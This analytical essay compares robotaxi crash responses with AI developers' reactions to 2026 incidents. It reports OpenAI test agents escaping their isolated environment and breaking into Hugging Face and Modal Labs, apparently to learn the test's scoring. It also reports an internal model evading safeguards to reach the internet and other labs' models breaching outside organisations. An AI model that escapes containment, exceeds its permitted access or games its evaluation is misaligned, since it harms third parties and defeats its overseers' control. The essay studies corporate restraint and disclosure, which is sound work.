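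GM had an obvious interest in giving a commercial reason for its decision instead of an embarrassing one. The explanations also overlap, because the suspension kept Cruise from earning money in its home market while its costs continued, and gave Waymo more than a year to get further ahead. Most likely, Cruise lost its permits because of the crash and the omission together, and GM then declined to fund the company for as long as recovery would take. GM might have given up eventually even if Cruise had told regulators everything, but probably not so soon.

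The evidence doesn't settle whether the crash led Uber to sell its self-driving unit. The NTSB completed its report a year before the sale and had no reason to examine the unit's finances. The long gap between the crash and the sale makes it unlikely that the crash alone forced Uber out, though it had already led Uber to close its Arizona test centre and stop driving on public roads for nine months.

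### Does hiding an incident cost more than the incident?

Cruise gained very little from its silence. It kept its California permits for three weeks, then lost them, along with the trust of the officials who would decide when it could return. This supports lesson 5, but it doesn't show that the omission did more harm than the accident, because nobody can separate what each contributed to the suspension. Uber's crash did the company serious harm even though Uber hadn't concealed it.

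Whether a company gains by hiding a failure depends on the chance of discovery. If, for example, keeping quiet saves $1 million and being caught costs an extra $10 million, silence saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. Cruise's chance of being caught was close to 100 percent, because the damaged car and the injured woman were on a public street, and several agencies that talk to each other had seen the same video or were going to ask for it.

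The robotaxi record therefore supports a narrower lesson: a company should tell its regulator about the worst part of an accident before anyone asks, at least when the regulator is likely to find out and can take away its permission to operate. The criminal settlement also suggests that openness helps even after a suspension, since prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the investigation it then published.

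### Did the careful company win?

The simplest reading of these events, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that Uber and Cruise were careless, Waymo was careful, and Waymo won. Waymo's low crash rate fits this reading, as does the fact that each state acted against the company responsible and not its competitors.

Cruise looked like one of the careful companies in 2018, when it kept two people in each test car and Uber had gone down to one. Five years later, Cruise lost its permits. Identifying a careless company before it fails is much harder than calling it careless afterward.

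Waymo's own record does not fully fit its reputation as the careful company. It had to recall its cars twice in 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes, and they also had trouble with floodwater and stopped school buses. If one of its cars had killed a road worker in May, people might now have a different view of which company was careful.

Tesla is a further complication because scrutiny of its software evidently didn't stop the company from expanding. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars that had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road while using the company's driver-assistance software. Tesla then rapidly expanded its driverless fleet in Texas in 2026. However, an investigation isn't a finding of fault, and this one concerned private cars with a human supposed to be in charge.

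Having a wealthy owner may explain a robotaxi company's survival as much as being careful does. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum that GM hoped to save in a year by giving up on Cruise. Waymo needed a good enough safety record to keep its permits, but it also needed a parent company willing to absorb losses that large.

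Lesson 6 therefore holds only in part. Regulators could tell one company from another, and an accident at one didn't ruin the rest. But these cases provide no evidence that passengers punished carelessness by switching companies. Uber's test cars weren't carrying passengers when the crash happened, and Cruise's customers stopped riding because the service was no longer running.

### What two failures can't show

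Uber and Cruise are well-known cases because each ended its robotaxi effort after a serious crash. Studying only those two would show serious failures coming before exits, because the cases were chosen for having both. Waymo kept growing after the two fatal crashes involving its cars. It wasn't directly responsible for either death, but any count of how often companies survive serious accidents should include cases like these.

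Comparing the open company with the evasive one can't isolate the effect of honesty, because the two cases also differ in many other ways. Uber was testing a prototype with an operator on board, in a state that required almost nothing of it, while Cruise was running a commercial driverless service under two state regulators. Uber's car killed someone, while Cruise's injured someone whom another driver had already hit.

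A better test of lesson 5 would track what happened to every robotaxi company that had a serious incident, whether or not the company was open about it. Researchers could identify most of these companies from crash reports, but they would miss any that successfully hid an incident, and those are the most likely to count against the lesson.

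## What AI developers and their rivals did after the incidents of 2026

After self-driving cars from Uber and Cruise each hurt someone on a public road, state authorities suspended the companies' permission to drive them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, and no authority ordered a suspension. OpenAI still stopped some of its work twice, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model. Both companies were more cautious than the law required, but their pauses were short and outsiders can verify very little about them.

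### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for a test of its models' full ability to attack computer systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. It described their actions as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the test. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

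Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Axios reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own products or its customers' data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

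Hugging Face detected an intrusion first, about a week before OpenAI's announcement, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore spoke soon after it knew, but it had been slow to find out. Its agents had communicated with each other in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in one of its internal systems in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. Uber, too, had known about its operators' phone use before its fatal crash.

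Other developers soon reported their own incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta reported one case in August, and Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. Counting OpenAI's two victims, models under test had entered the computers of at least nine outside organisations.

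### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks well. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, so the pause probably delayed the release by weeks rather than months.

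OpenAI had promised more than this in 2025, when it said that if a model's capabilities reached a level it called critical, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the promise in an August letter asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces the letter and notes that OpenAI had just applied its critical threshold to Astra. The company locked the model down and added precautions, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

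The second pause also followed an escape. In September, an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost" in the company's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say how long the pause lasted or put a figure on the cost.

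On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A halted release is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, because customers can see that the product hasn't arrived.

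Anthropic also stopped some work over the summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei later admitted that imperfect filtering of broken training environments had contributed to Anthropic's own incidents.

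### A slower pace, in principle

In June, Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, but its pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers had to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. He thought that even one or two extra years, if developers used them well, could greatly reduce the danger.

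Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. This was the only step it took without waiting for anyone else, and it didn't promise to slow down alone.

Altman agreed that developers should slow the pace and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said slowing down didn't mean stopping. He acknowledged that safety measures had significant costs, but said competition between American companies was no excuse for recklessness, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

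Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Any slowdown would therefore have to come from the companies.

OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators shows that one developer can copy another's precaution. This counts slightly in the industry's favour, because the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment copied their rivals' careless moves. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying a model.

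### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

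Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users, and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

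As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had delayed models before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. In February 2025, the company spent nearly a week checking whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei called that short delay "painful" because of market pressure, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said this probably gave up much of a several-month lead,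 according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary.

The newest delay is therefore not Anthropic's longest, but unlike the earlier ones, it comes before training, when a developer can still prevent theft of the new model and keep it from causing harm inside the company.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

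This doesn't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay. The delay first became public on 26 October, in Anthropic's share prospectus, and Google had probably trained most or all of Neon by then. If a rival does benefit, the effect should appear next year, when Anthropic's postponed model would otherwise have come out.

Anthropic kept releasing models without waiting for OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and two more models followed on 9 November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

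Customers don't seem to have left Anthropic over its incidents. Its revenue kept growing fast in the third quarter, though it had announced its three break-ins in the first month of that quarter. Some of the new revenue may have come from customers who left OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, but total revenue can't show whether it did.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that the danger had become so great that a developer should stop even if its rivals continue. He denied that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, and expected that one company's decision to stop would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that the danger had reached that point, but was less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

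The events of the autumn only weakly support Irving's argument. Anthropic delayed its training after OpenAI had paused twice, but said the decision was unrelated to any incident, and Google didn't follow either company.

Developers also find it hard to respond to restraint that they can't see, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether others had comparable standards.

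OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, had changed over time. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that developers can't easily compare their perplexity figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

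### The same questions for cars and models

| | Uber, March 2018 | Cruise, October 2023 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | A pedestrian, who died | A pedestrian, whom the car dragged | Hugging Face and at least one other company |
| Who stopped the work? | Uber, then Arizona | California, then Cruise | OpenAI |
| How much stopped? | All driving on public roads, for nine months | All driverless service | Some training, for a few weeks |
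| What did rivals do? | Waymo opened driverless rides in 2020 | Waymo roughly tripled its paid rides in 2024 | Anthropic and Google released new models |
| What became of the company? | It sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 | GM stopped funding it after 14 months | It is still developing and selling models |

The injuries are an obvious reason for the different outcomes. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the theft of code is much less serious than a woman ending up under a car. OpenAI's lighter treatment therefore doesn't prove that the authorities are softer on AI, although they did have fewer powers to use.

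OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked its own research systems as well as Hugging Face, so the company bore part of the harm itself. Any company that had lost control of software on its own network would want to repair it, even if it cared about no one else.

A training pause is also easier to afford than a pause in service. Waymo loses fares the day it stops driving on freeways, but an AI developer can stop training and keep selling its existing models. It loses business only months later, if a rival's next model is better. This may be why AI developers have paused voluntarily more often than one would expect from companies under such pressure. The public can therefore learn little from a training pause about how a developer would act if safety required it to withdraw its best-selling model.

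### How much restraint the pauses show

Anthropic's position changed over the year. In June it was willing to slow down only if every rival did, and in September it still made no promise to slow down alone. By November it had postponed a major training run while Google was releasing new models. The postponement is some evidence against the claim in the employees' statement that competition keeps any one company from slowing down.

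The size of the sacrifice depends on how close the race is. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a head start is worth what Gan's standard setting assumes, losing six weeks would reduce a developer's chance of beating a rival from 50 percent to about 47 percent. That loss is real but hardly ruinous, and it is smaller if research continues in the meantime.

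Six weeks also doesn't slow Anthropic much at its current pace. METR, which worked inside the company from August to October, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At double speed, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still achieve in a year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old pace.

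The sceptics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and published the essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk that might let competitors get ahead. In this view, Anthropic then presented the same delay to the public as leadership.

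But the prospectus is also evidence that the delay was not only marketing. In it, Anthropic told investors about the delay before they bought shares, when bad news could have lowered the price, and a false statement would have exposed the company to legal action. The essay came too late to raise more money from the offering, though it could still have helped Anthropic's reputation.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Investors might like caution, or they might not have thought six weeks mattered. The rise might also have had little to do with the essay, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at the close that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares.

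The delay serves both Anthropic's self-interest and safety. Better security for the new model's weights keeps them away from criminals and foreign governments, and it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A company might delay for that second reason alone. The alignment work is a better test of whether Anthropic will make sacrifices to reduce harm to others, but Amodei didn't say how much of the six weeks was for security and how much for alignment.

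Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. A draft bill it had promoted in Congress leaked in October. The bill would have let the government halt a model only in narrow circumstances and would have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies usually win over regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. The leaked bill is a reason to judge Anthropic by its lobbying as well as its publications, but the delay was still real.

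Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead criticizes Anthropic for encouraging others to hurry by racing to build superintelligence, even though it says it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He argues that a company could set a good example from second place. The six-week delay doesn't answer this criticism, because Anthropic hasn't said it would accept being second for long.

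Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and the company will decide for itself when the model is secure enough to train. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check both if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and records of how staff use each new model, but Amodei hasn't said that anyone will get that access.

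The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic showed modest restraint, which also served their interests. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic accepted a delay that its prospectus described as a risk. Neither company has yet shown that it would hold back for long while losing customers to a less careful rival. January will be a harder test for Anthropic if its security work is unfinished and Google has the better model.

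### Whether openness paid

OpenAI had little to gain by hiding the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected an intrusion and had good reason to trace it, so silence would probably have failed, as it did for Cruise. OpenAI went public within two days of detecting the activity, so it didn't have to explain a cover-up as well as a break-in. This is consistent with lesson 5, but we can't tell from this case how much concealment would have hurt OpenAI.

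Google's case shows that a developer can disclose an incident late without facing the consequences Cruise did. Google disclosed its model's break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal made enquiries. It released four frontier models in the next two months, and there is no sign that the delay lost it customers or permission to operate. Google may not have known about the break-ins for the whole four months, so the delay doesn't prove that it hid them.

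The difference is partly legal, because no American regulator could suspend Google's model the way California suspended Cruise's cars. A developer that hides an incident risks bad publicity and perhaps fines or lawsuits. Anthropic now has another reason to be honest, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But investors care most about incidents that might affect the share price.

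Many warning signs never reach outsiders. OpenAI's agents behaved strangely in May, but the public learned about it only because the company described it in August, after the attack had forced an investigation. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company could probably have kept those signs to itself. Lesson 5 therefore holds for AI mainly when an incident has a victim who can detect it.

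OpenAI's openness had a wider benefit. Its announcement probably prompted internal reviews at Anthropic and Meta, which both reported their own break-ins within about two weeks. It probably also made their reports less embarrassing, because OpenAI had just reported a worse incident.

### Why no careless company has dropped out

According to Lesson 6, the careless competitor should drop out and the careful one should gain, but no frontier AI developer has left the market since July. Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI would have had trouble finding a supplier with a clean record, because models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations too. By contrast, when Cruise lost its permits, its passengers could ride with Waymo, which had no comparable scandal.

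Careful companies might also find it easier to hire. Amodei says that when a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in adopting the practice. If so, competition for scarce engineers could reward safety even when customers don't notice it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices just to get the job, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts people.

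The developers describe caution as a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and its essay calls for shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its view is consistent with Google releasing model after model while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of theirs back.

An AI developer could still quit because of the incidents. GM and Uber each gave up on robotaxis more than a year after their crashes, and fewer than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. But GM and Uber were losing money on robotaxis, whereas Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. A similar incident would drive out a company in that position only if it frightened away many customers or led to a government order.
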